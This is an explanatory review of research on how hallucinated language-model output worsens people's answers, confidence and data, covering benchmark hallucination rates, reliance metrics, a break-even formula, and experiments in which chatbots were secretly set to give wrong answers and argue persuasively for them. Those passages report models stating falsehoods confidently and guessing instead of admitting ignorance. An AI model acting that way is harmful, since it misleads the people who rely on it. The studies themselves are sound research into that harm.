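# How hallucinated output from language models degrades users' decisions and the data they produce

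## What a hallucination is and how its effect on a user is measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, draft reports and label data. The text reads smoothly whether or not it is correct. Researchers call fluent output a hallucination when it is false, or when the source it should have been based on does not support it.

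Much of the damage from a hallucination comes from what people do with it. A lawyer may cite a case that does not exist, and an annotator, whose job is to write or label examples for a dataset, may copy an invented detail into it. The basic research question is how much hallucinations worsen people's decisions and written work. A harder question is whether they affect the work even of people who notice the error and reject it.

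### False output and unfaithful output

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, provides a plain example of false output. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, so a model that answers 28.0 has produced a falsehood, and anyone with a good reference table can show it.

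Output is unfaithful when it departs from a given source, whether or not it is true. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites Whisper, OpenAI's speech-transcription system, which put invented content into transcripts of medical conversations. If such a transcript mentioned a drug that nobody named in the recording, it would be unfaithful even if the patient did take that drug. Output can also be faithful to its source but false. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary shown with search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact.

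Definitions of hallucination vary. Shao defines hallucinations by their inaccuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how users handle wrong chatbot answers, defines them as plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence or decision context. The choice of definition matters when scoring a user's work, because a quiz answer is judged against the truth, while a summary or dataset entry based on a document is judged against that document. Data quality then means how faithful, accurate and complete the person's text or label is compared with a reference answer.

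### How often current models answer wrongly when they do not know

The company behind AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis, tests AI models and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each. The name invites a misreading, since the figure is not the share of all answers that are false. A grading model sorts each answer into one of four classes: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, then divides as follows:

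hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. The other responses in that group are partial answers or admissions of ignorance.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, reports scores of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra also answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can know a lot and still guess often.

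The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is much lower than its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly. Its hallucination rate of 11% applies to the remaining 42%, so it gave between four and five wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Combined with its hallucination rate of 50%, that implies about 65 correct and 17 wrong answers per hundred.

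Even those figures do not carry over to everyday use. Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer. The models work without web search or documents, and the 2025 version of the test told them to answer only if confident. The rate therefore measures how readily a model guesses from memory. It covers only false output, not output that misrepresents a source, because the models are given no source. The rate can also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI flagship model and the next, on an older set of questions. The newer set leaves out questions that had become too easy, so rates from the two sets are not strictly comparable.

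### Planted errors and errors from ordinary use

Most experiments on users rely on planted errors. The researchers write a wrong answer themselves, select one from a model's past output, or prompt a model to produce one, and then show it to participants. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate how the errors arose in 18 studies and label them "naturalistic" in only one, a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used chatbots as medical assistants.

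Planting errors lets researchers know in advance which answers are wrong, show every participant the same ones, and avoid making people sit through hundreds of correct answers to reach a few mistakes. But the researchers then decide how often the AI fails. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a classifier that was right 86% of the time and picked the cases so that participants saw it fail on half of them. Such a design can measure how one wrong answer affects a person, but estimating the damage from a year of normal use also requires knowing how often wrong answers occur.

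Planted errors may also differ in kind from real hallucinations. Models tend to hallucinate where their knowledge runs out, which may well be where the user knows little too. An experimenter's error on a familiar topic could be easier to catch, but it could equally be harder if the experimenter took care to make it convincing.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between users' skepticism, verification and reliance, which they argue studies often conflate. Skepticism means recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source. Reliance is whether the response affects the user's decision. If an airline's chatbot gives a traveller the wrong refund rule, for example, the three are whether the traveller suspects the answer needs checking, whether they look up the airline's written policy,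 and whether they book the flight because of the answer.

Any of the three can occur without the others. The traveller might doubt the answer but book anyway for lack of time, or reject it on a hunch without finding the error. Verification can also fail, as when someone opens the policy page, misreads it and is reassured. Blanchard and colleagues therefore want researchers to record attempted and successful verification separately.

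They found that nearly every study measures reliance, but most do not measure the steps before it. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, and ten examine nothing else. Six also examine verification and two also examine skepticism, but none covers all three. As a result, when a warning label changes people's final answers, researchers often infer that it made people suspicious without measuring suspicion. Two users who give the same wrong answer may have failed at different points, one by never doubting the chatbot and the other by checking badly, and researchers cannot distinguish these failures from the final answers alone.

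The review focuses on chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. Few studies examine these chatbots directly, so much of its evidence comes from related settings such as quizzes, AI-assisted search and simulated advice.

Reliance is a behaviour that can occur without trust, which is a feeling. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Overreliance means following model output when it is wrong. Ignoring correct output is called underreliance, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that both can make results worse. Psychologists often explain overreliance by automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Another possible explanation is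 anchoring, in which a first answer influences later judgement even when people know it is doubtful.

The most visible form of overreliance in written work is adoption, in which the user copies or rewords the model's wrong claim in their own text. Wrong output might also influence a person's work without appearing in it, and a count of copied errors would miss this.

### Two numbers for reliance

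Schemmer and colleagues have each person answer first without help, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. The first answer shows which people would have agreed with correct advice anyway. The researchers calculate two ratios from the two answers and the advice, because a single figure for how often people follow an AI would not separate following good advice, which is sensible, from following bad advice.

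Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

Here are ten invented decisions by one person who has to say whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake:

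| Review | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Counts towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | wrong | right | right | RAIR (switched) |
| 2 | wrong | right | wrong | RAIR (did not switch) |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | RAIR (did not switch) |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | RSR (kept) |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | RSR (kept) |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | RSR (kept) |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | RSR (gave up a right answer) |
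| 8 | right | right | right | neither |
| 9 | right | right | right | neither |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | neither |

RAIR is 1 out of 3, or 33%, and RSR is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The AI's advice led the person to correct their answer to review 1 and to change a right answer to a wrong one on review 7. Accuracy doesn't show these changes, because the person had six right answers both before and after the advice. Reviews 8 to 10 are excluded from both ratios because the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer all match, so it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

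The real experiment produced similar results. Schemmer and colleagues gave about 200 people 16 hotel reviews each. Among those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. When these people had the right answer and then received wrong advice, they abandoned their answer 28% of the time. They were even worse at taking good advice, rejecting it in 70% of the cases where it would have corrected them.

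The two ratios can move in opposite directions, which is the main argument for keeping both. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's advice. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR relative to explanations that listed the important features, meaning people took more of the good advice. They also lowered RSR relative to no explanation, meaning people resisted less of the bad advice.

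The method has limits for chatbots. Answering before seeing the advice is itself a cognitive forcing function, a step in an interface that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. It may therefore produce less overreliance than ordinary use, where people often ask because they have no answer yet. The ratios also suit questions with one right answer. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, a language model's output can be partly correct, and a page of text with one invented sentence cannot be scored as simply right or wrong.

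### Worse than what?

Suppose an experiment finds that people who saw wrong answers from a chatbot scored 60% on a test, and people who saw correct answers scored 85%. The 25-point gap includes any benefit from the correct answers, so measuring the harm from the wrong ones requires a comparison with people who had no chatbot. If those people also score 60%, the wrong answers did no net harm to scores, and the users who saw them only missed out on help. If people with no chatbot score 75%, the wrong answers lowered scores by 15 points.

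The 85% in this example is the correct-AI baseline, which is how well people do on the same task with accurate model output. The no-AI baseline is the score of people with no model output. People given an incorrect suggestion can do worse than the correct-AI baseline without doing worse than the no-AI baseline. Many experiments support only a comparison with the correct-AI baseline, because every participant gets AI output and only its correctness varies. That comparison is useful to a developer who wants to know how much fixing the errors would improve users' performance. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors the tool needs to compare doctors working without it to doctors who get a realistic mix of right and wrong answers from it.

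What counts as "no AI" also varies. Blanchard and colleagues list conventional search and people's ordinary resources among the usual comparisons, and both are stricter comparisons than unaided memory. They also list groups who used the AI without a warning. Researchers can use such a group to measure the warning's effect, but it can't replace a group working without the model.

Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study gave their first answers before seeing any advice, so those answers can serve as a rough no-AI baseline. In the group without explanations, accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. That result combines good and bad advice in equal parts. The RSR of 72% isolates the bad advice, but it covers only cases where the person started out right, so it can measure losses but not gains. Some people might also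 have changed a right answer on a second look without any advice. To separate that from the effect of the AI, an experiment would need another group who answer twice and see nothing in between.

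## Theory: when wrong text makes a person's work worse

RAIR and RSR describe how people respond to good and bad advice. Whether the advice helps them overall also depends on how often they would be right alone and how often the AI is right. A simple estimate needs four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- h is the person's accuracy without help.
- p is the AI's accuracy.
- a is the person's RAIR (switching when the AI is right).
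- s is the person's RSR (holding firm when the AI is wrong).

### The net effect of advice

Advice corrects a person's error only if the person starts out wrong (probability 1 − h), the AI is right (p) and the person switches to its answer (a). If the AI fails equally often on the questions the person gets wrong and on the others, the two err independently, so the probabilities multiply and the expected gain is (1 − h)·p·a.

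Advice can also mislead someone who was right. The person must start out right (h), the AI must be wrong (1 − p) and the person must give up the right answer (1 − s). The expected loss is h·(1 − p)·(1 − s), so:

change in accuracy = (1 − h)·p·a − h·(1 − p)·(1 − s)

Setting the change to zero and solving for p gives the break-even accuracy of the AI:

p* = h(1 − s) / [(1 − h)a + h(1 − s)]

An AI more accurate than p* raises the person's accuracy on average, and a less accurate one lowers it.

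*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found an h of 0.708, an a of 0.643 and an s of 0.646 in physicians answering dermatology questions. With these values, p* = (0.708 × 0.354) / (0.708 × 0.354 + 0.292 × 0.643), or about 0.57. An AI that was right more than about 57% of the time could therefore help these physicians, even though they were right 71% of the time on their own, because they followed 64% of the good advice that contradicted them but only 35% of the bad.

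Now take a specialist who is right 90% of the time and has the same a and s. The numerator rises to 0.319, the other part of the denominator falls to 0.064, and p* is about 0.83. The formula gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| AI's accuracy | Person right 70.8% of the time | Person right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −3.1 | −12.7 |
| 60% | +1.2 | −8.9 |
| 70% | +5.6 | −5.1 |
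| 80% | +10.0 | −1.2 |
| 90% | +14.4 | +2.6 |

Skilled users make few errors for the AI to fix and have many right answers that it could make wrong, so the same tool can help an average user and harm an expert. Experts may be better at spotting bad advice, which would raise their s, but s would have to rise from 65% to about 90% to bring the specialist's break-even point back down to 0.57.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. If someone follows right and wrong advice equally often, their accuracy changes by a(p − h), where a is how often they follow the advice, p is the AI's accuracy and h is their own accuracy without it. The advice then helps only if the AI is more accurate than the person. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove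 a related result for yes-or-no decisions where people see the AI's answer from the start. People who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones do no better on average than the AI alone. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who follows a random 70% of its recommendations will be right 58% of the time on average.

### Where the formula breaks down

The assumption that a person's errors and the AI's are independent is doubtful, since hard questions tend to be hard for both. In the physicians' data, the AI was wrong on 9% of the decisions that the physicians got right unaided (48 of 521) and on 20% of those they got wrong (44 of 215). When their errors overlap, the AI has fewer chances to correct people and fewer chances to mislead them. The lost corrections matter more than the avoided mistakes when people follow good advice more often than bad.

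The formula's error is small in this case. The AI was right on 87.5% of the decisions, and at that accuracy the formula predicts a gain of 13.3 points. Using the actual overlap between the errors lowers the prediction to 12.6 points, and the real gain was 11.8. The remaining gap comes from six decisions in which a physician abandoned a right answer that the AI had agreed with, which the formula assumes never happens.

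The formula is less accurate for the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. It predicts a loss of 1.2 points for the group that saw no explanations, and the actual loss was 1.6. It predicts a gain of 0.7 points for the group that saw explanations, and the actual gain was 2.5. Both predictions are in the right direction, but the second misses most of the effect. The rate of planted errors also matters a lot. If the AI had been right at its normal rate of 86% instead of half the time, the formula would predict a gain of about 9 points for the first group instead of a loss.

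That last calculation assumes a and s would have stayed the same, which is the formula's other weak point. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on highly accurate systems and too little on poor ones, so a and s probably change with p. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds this into a simulation. At each step, a user either solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer, or checks it, then updates their beliefs about the AI based on the result. In such a model, people can learn to stop checking after a run of good answers, which leaves them less prepared for the next bad one.

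The break-even point, the AI accuracy above which advice improves decisions, also varies with whether users think a cited source supports the answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians judged that the source supported the AI's answer, they corrected 77% of their initial errors after correct advice (a) and kept 35% of their initially correct answers after wrong advice (s). When they saw no support, a was 34% and s was 92%. With unaided accuracy held at 70.8%, the break-even point is about 0.67 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. Both are rough estimates because the two values of s come from only 23 and 25 decisions.

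The formula also assumes that the person has already formed an answer. Reading AI text first may change how hard the person thinks.

### Why people accept wrong text

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people follow wrong advice. These overlap in practice, but each makes a prediction that could distinguish it from the others.

One reason wrong text can make a person's work worse is that checking it takes too much time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI and then decide how thoroughly to check the result. Shallow checks catch obvious errors, while deeper ones mean redoing the calculation, consulting other sources or asking an expert. A worker who finds an error must also redo the task. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches every error. If the AI gets one in five answers wrong, the worker spends an average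 of 25 minutes checking for each error found. If it gets one in 20 wrong, that rises to 100 minutes. A worker who is short of time therefore has good reason to check less as the AI improves.

On this account, people should resist more wrong answers when checking is easier, even if the answers are worded the same. Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources make checking easier, whereas explanations may only make an answer feel complete. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) fits this argument. It found that explanations rarely helped people to accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and that in many studies they made matters worse. The physicians' results are harder to reconcile with the account, because the physicians had the source text and still gave up most of their right answers when it seemed to support a wrong one.

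Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users also confuse polished style with reliability, because models state made-up claims in the same confident prose as facts. If so, rewriting a wrong claim in clumsy or hesitant language should make people less likely to accept it. This should hold even when the claim takes just as long to check and people believe a human wrote it.

Automation bias depends on who or what people think produced the answer. The natural test is to show the same wrong text to two groups, telling one that it came from a computer and the other that it came from a colleague. If people have automation bias, the first group will follow the text more often. Chanda and colleagues instead expect automation bias to produce a high RAIR and an RSR near zero. Because the physicians' RSR was 65%, they conclude that the physicians did not defer indiscriminately. But this result rules out only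 extreme automation bias. A milder bias might have lowered RSR to 65% from, say, 85%, and detecting it would require a comparison with human advice.

Anchoring doesn't require trust in the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who answer before seeing advice may anchor on their own first guess. This would lower their RAIR and raise their RSR, making them look more stubborn in such experiments than they are in ordinary use. An AI's answer could also anchor people if they see it first. Suppose the true value is 100 and a chatbot gives 140. Under anchoring, people who reject 140 would still guess too high, perhaps 115, and people who saw 60 would guess too low.

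The remaining explanation is that people put in less effort once they have an answer. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that advice given before a person decides how much information to gather can make the final decision worse, even if the person chooses sensibly how much to search. In an invented example, a thorough search gives someone a 90% chance of being right but takes effort that they value at 15 percentage points, for a net value of 75. Without a search they would have a 50% chance, so they search. If an AI then offers an answer that is 80% likely to be right, searching as well would raise the chance to 93%, but the net value would be only 78, so they accept the AI's answer without searching. They are 5 points better off by their own valuation, but their decision is 10 points less likely to be right. If the decision is a diagnosis or a label in a dataset, other people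 bear much of the harm from that lower accuracy.

Withdrawn effort should leave people knowing less about the question, whether the AI's answer is right or wrong. Those who reject the answer should make more errors, but the errors should not lean towards it. In the example of the chatbot that said 140, their guesses would scatter more widely around 100, whereas anchoring would shift them upwards. Both mechanisms could influence people who don't adopt the answer, and the formula has no term for either, though withdrawn effort would in effect lower h.

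### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Psychologists often distinguish System 1, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, the reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. In cognitive offloading, people hand over part of a task, such as a sum to a calculator, but keep control of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny and without using System 2.

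Shaw and Nave expect surrender when people are short of time, know little about the subject, face a complex task, trust AI or want to avoid effort. They propose that a fluent, confident answer weakens the feeling that something is wrong, which normally prompts a person to stop and think. An awkward or surprising answer can strengthen that feeling. They treat automation bias as a matter of specific errors in using automated tools, and surrender as a broader habit of dependence.

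Shaw and Nave ran experiments that secretly varied whether a chatbot was right. People's accuracy rose when its answers were correct and fell when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this the behavioural signature of surrender, but it is weak evidence for their theory in particular. Every explanation above predicts the same pattern, since it appears whenever people follow some good advice and some bad. Their measure of surrender has a similar problem, because it counts anyone who consulted the AI and gave its wrong answer, including people who checked it but missed the error.

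Their more distinctive prediction is that people who surrender should become more confident even when they are wrong. Someone who knowingly skips a check to save time has no reason to feel surer of the answer. A rise in confidence would therefore suggest that saving time isn't the whole explanation, although the text's fluency could also make people more confident.

Evidence from education can also be read in more than one way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI cut the time students spent on maths problems and reduced the knowledge they gained. It attributes this to surrender because calculators and search engines caused no such decline. But the result could be explained equally well by students making less effort, without assuming a third system.

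Researchers also disagree about whether people know they are surrendering. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes a person who adopts the AI's decision without realising they have handed it over. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which applies the idea to software teams, allows that surrender can be intentional, though the team may not notice how much understanding it is losing. If deliberate surrender counts, the concept overlaps with reasonable decisions to save time.

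Deferring to an AI can be the best policy. A person who always follows it has an a of 1 and an s of 0, so the formula reduces to p − h. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who cannot detect an AI's errors should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are on average. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study finished at 82.6%, and would have scored about five points higher by copying every AI answer. Shaw and Nave also write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal when the system is statistically superior.

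But users rarely know how accurate the AI is on the question in front of them. A model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time about an obscure drug, and its answers may sound just as confident. The formula counts all errors equally, although one invented court case could harm a lawyer more than several missed precedents. People who defer for good reasons are therefore likely to defer less when the stakes rise or when they learn that the AI does badly on a topic. People who have surrendered are likely to change much less, unless something prompts them to start thinking again.

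## Experiments in which the public answers questions with wrong AI advice

Shaw and Nave included a no-AI baseline in their first experiment. They asked 359 people in a university laboratory to solve seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some work. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

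The researchers had 121 people work alone and let the other 238 consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, and briefly explain each answer.

People who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14 (15 in the paper's abstract).

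The 14-point loss is an average over everyone who could have consulted the chatbot, but participants consulted it on only 53% of the problems where it was wrong. When they did, they followed its wrong advice 80% of the time. If those who didn't consult it did as well as people who had no chatbot, those who did consult it got only about 19% right. This estimate is rough, because people may have consulted the chatbot on the problems they found hardest. But it is close to the result of the second experiment, in which people who used the chatbot at least twice, and had no time limit, got 20% right when it was wrong.

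Unusually, these planted errors matched people's own intuitions. People working alone got more than half of the problems wrong, so many of those who repeated the chatbot's error would have made a mistake without it, which keeps the measured loss small. People also have little reason to doubt an answer that fits their hunch. But readers often have no hunch about an invented fact, and the sensible response may be to give no answer.

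### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments on whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline a question. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films. One question was what pet Asenath has in the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams*. She has a cat, but StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash said at different times that it was a monkey, a falcon or a dove. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers also counted blanks and random typing as declining.

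In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model failed to reply to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers, and the share of questions declined fell from 44% to 3%. In the last experiment, they displayed the AI's answer beside every question, and the share fell from 35% to 1% among people with no money at stake. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

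The wrong advice lowered the number of correct answers. In Study 2, where no money was at stake, people with AI answered 10.0% of all six questions correctly, compared with 27.6% for people without AI. Declining less often is not harmful in itself, because giving the AI's answer instead of "I don't know" would have helped people if the AI had been right.

When people guess at questions they would otherwise have skipped, they probably get most of them wrong, which lowers the share of their answers that are correct. But extra guessing cannot explain a fall in the number of correct answers. Someone who knows two answers out of six and guesses the other four still gets at least two right.

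The published averages make it possible to separate the two effects. People without AI declined 17.3% of the questions in Study 2, so they answered 82.7%, and 27.6 ÷ 82.7 gives an accuracy of 33% on the questions they answered. People with AI answered 98.6%, and 10.0 ÷ 98.6 gives 10%. The same calculation for the other groups gives the last two columns of this table:

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct out of all, no AI | Correct out of all, with AI | Correct out of answered, no AI | Correct out of answered, with AI |
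| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% | 42% | 18% |
| Study 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% | 41% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 45% | 17% |
| Study 4, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% | 41% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% | 45% | 15% |

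Extra guessing can explain at most 5 points of the 23-point fall in accuracy in Study 2, from 33% to 10%. If the AI had only made people attempt more questions, and they had got every extra one wrong, they would still have had 27.6 right answers per hundred questions. With 98.6 attempts, their accuracy would have been 28%. The other 18 points come from questions that people would have answered correctly without the AI. In Study 4, where more people declined to answer without the AI, extra guessing could explain up to 14 points of a 34-point fall.

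People with AI scored about as well as they would have by copying its answers. The AI's recorded answers were not all wrong according to the researchers' key. One of its three answers to a question about a cartoon turtle said that it was green, which matches the key. One of its three answers about a football team's kit said white with blue trim, and the key has "white". A participant who copied every suggestion could expect to get 6% of the questions right, or 11% if the researchers also accepted the kit answer. Scores without payment ranged from 7% to 11%, so these people may have used very little of what they knew about the films.

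The no-AI group may not have relied on memory alone. Participants worked online, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers. If some people without AI searched the web while people with AI felt no need to, that difference explains part of the gap between the groups. The wrong advice would still have harmed people's answers, but by reducing their effort rather than by making them forget what they knew.

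### Confidence in wrong answers

In Study 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, the average was 29.6, close to the 27.6% of questions they got right. With AI, the average was 75.9, although they got only 10.0% right. The ratings covered every question, so the no-AI average probably includes low ratings from people who declined to answer. Those ratings cannot explain the gap, because even if they were all zero, the average for the remaining answers would be only about 36.

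Confidence rose less in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and part of the rise was justified. People with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. The chatbot was right about half the time, which put its users' accuracy at roughly 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. Confidence therefore rose by about 12 points and accuracy by about 5. The number of wrong answers people received from the chatbot made no clear difference to their confidence.

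In a later experiment, participants rated their confidence after each problem. They were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. They were still more likely to be correct on the problems where they felt more confident.

Shaw and Nave treat this extra confidence as a sign of cognitive surrender, but there is a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks chatbots are right about three-quarters of the time, and who copies a chatbot's answer, should report a confidence of about 75. That belief would be reasonable for many questions but badly wrong for six that researchers had picked because a model failed on them. To distinguish surrender from a reasonable but mistaken belief, researchers would need to ask people beforehand how accurate they expected the AI to be.

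### Payment for accuracy

Both research teams tested whether people resist wrong advice better when they have money at stake. In Studies 2 to 4 by Marcoccia and colleagues, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under that rule, answering makes sense only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right.

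Payment reduced how often people consulted the AI, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. With payment, the share of all questions that people with AI got right rose by 6 or 7 percentage points in each experiment. They declined to answer more often in Studies 3 and 4, where the researchers reminded them of the rule at every question, but still on only 7% or 8% of questions. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this. Payment raised declining by similar amounts with and without AI.

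Even when they were paid, most people with AI answered when they should have declined. Under the payment rule, people with AI lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over six questions, while people without AI lost 3 to 7 cents. Anyone could have avoided a loss by leaving all six questions blank.

In Studies 3 and 4, payment closed a little over a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI. In Study 2 it closed much less, because payment also helped people without AI. This difference matters for interpreting Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which offered participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Among participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the share who rejected its advice rose from 20% to 42%. Accuracy on all problems where the chatbot was wrong, whether or not participants consulted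 it, rose from 31% to 46%.

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced surrender, and participants did reject more wrong advice. But they were also better at solving problems on their own. Accuracy on the one problem each participant solved without the chatbot rose from 42% to 64%, a larger increase than on problems with wrong advice. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without payment and feedback and about 19 points with them. The 19-point figure is uncertain because the baseline is a single problem per person, but there is no sign that the harm shrank.

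The type of question probably explains why the two teams' results differ. People can solve more reasoning puzzles by trying harder, so payment raises their scores even without AI. Trying harder does little to help them answer a question about a film detail they never noticed, so on those questions payment helps mainly by making them more cautious about the AI.

If people follow wrong advice because checking it takes too long, they should follow it more often under time pressure. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds per problem and 257 people unlimited time. The hurried group didn't consult the chatbot more often (50% of problems, against 54%), and when they consulted it, they followed its wrong advice about as often (72%, against 75%). They got fewer problems right, but accuracy also fell without a chatbot, from 47% to 33%. The researchers counted unfinished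 answers as wrong. These results are weak evidence against the checking explanation, because 30 seconds also leaves little time to type a question and read the reply.

### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback by itself and offered no payment for accuracy.

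Their third experiment involved 420 psychology students. Each student first answered 30 questions about science, probability, logic and facts, choosing between two options and rating their confidence. The students then received advice on five of those questions. Some had text conversations of up to five minutes with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and others saw only a one-line hint. For the first four questions, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The researchers told half of the students the correct answer after each question.

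The fifth question tested the effect of this record. The researchers chose the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%, and had the assistant argue for the wrong option. These are the shares of students who gave up their right answer after a conversation:

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
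| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |

Feedback helped students resist an assistant that had always been wrong. Their relative self-reliance (RSR) was 79% with feedback and 52% without it. Students without feedback were not clearly better at resisting the assistant that had always been wrong than the one that had always been right, because the difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance.

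Feedback carried a risk for students with the always-right assistant. After seeing confirmation four times in a row that it was right, they were the most likely to believe its first false claim, with an RSR of only 33%. This fits the argument that people check less as a system becomes more accurate, although these students learned of its accuracy from an authority and not from their own use.

Feedback offered students limited protection when they were unsure of their first answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had answered with little confidence, and the assistant always argued for the other option, which was right about half the time. After giving four wrong answers, the assistant persuaded 61% of the students who got feedback and 89% of those who didn't. These figures exaggerate its influence, because people with little confidence often change their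 minds anyway. Jones and colleagues had no group that answered twice without advice, so they used the students' confidence ratings to estimate how many would have switched by chance. The estimate was about 40%, compared with about 3% in the third experiment, where the students were sure.

Students often recognised that the assistant was unreliable but followed it anyway, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed much of their reliance on it. In the first experiment, they rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong assistant's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% sided with it on the fifth question. In the second, without feedback, they correctly judged that the always-right assistant made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, but followed both about equally.

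Some personal traits predicted resistance to wrong advice better than others. Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them in the first experiment, but the second did not replicate this result.

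### An assistant told to argue for falsehoods

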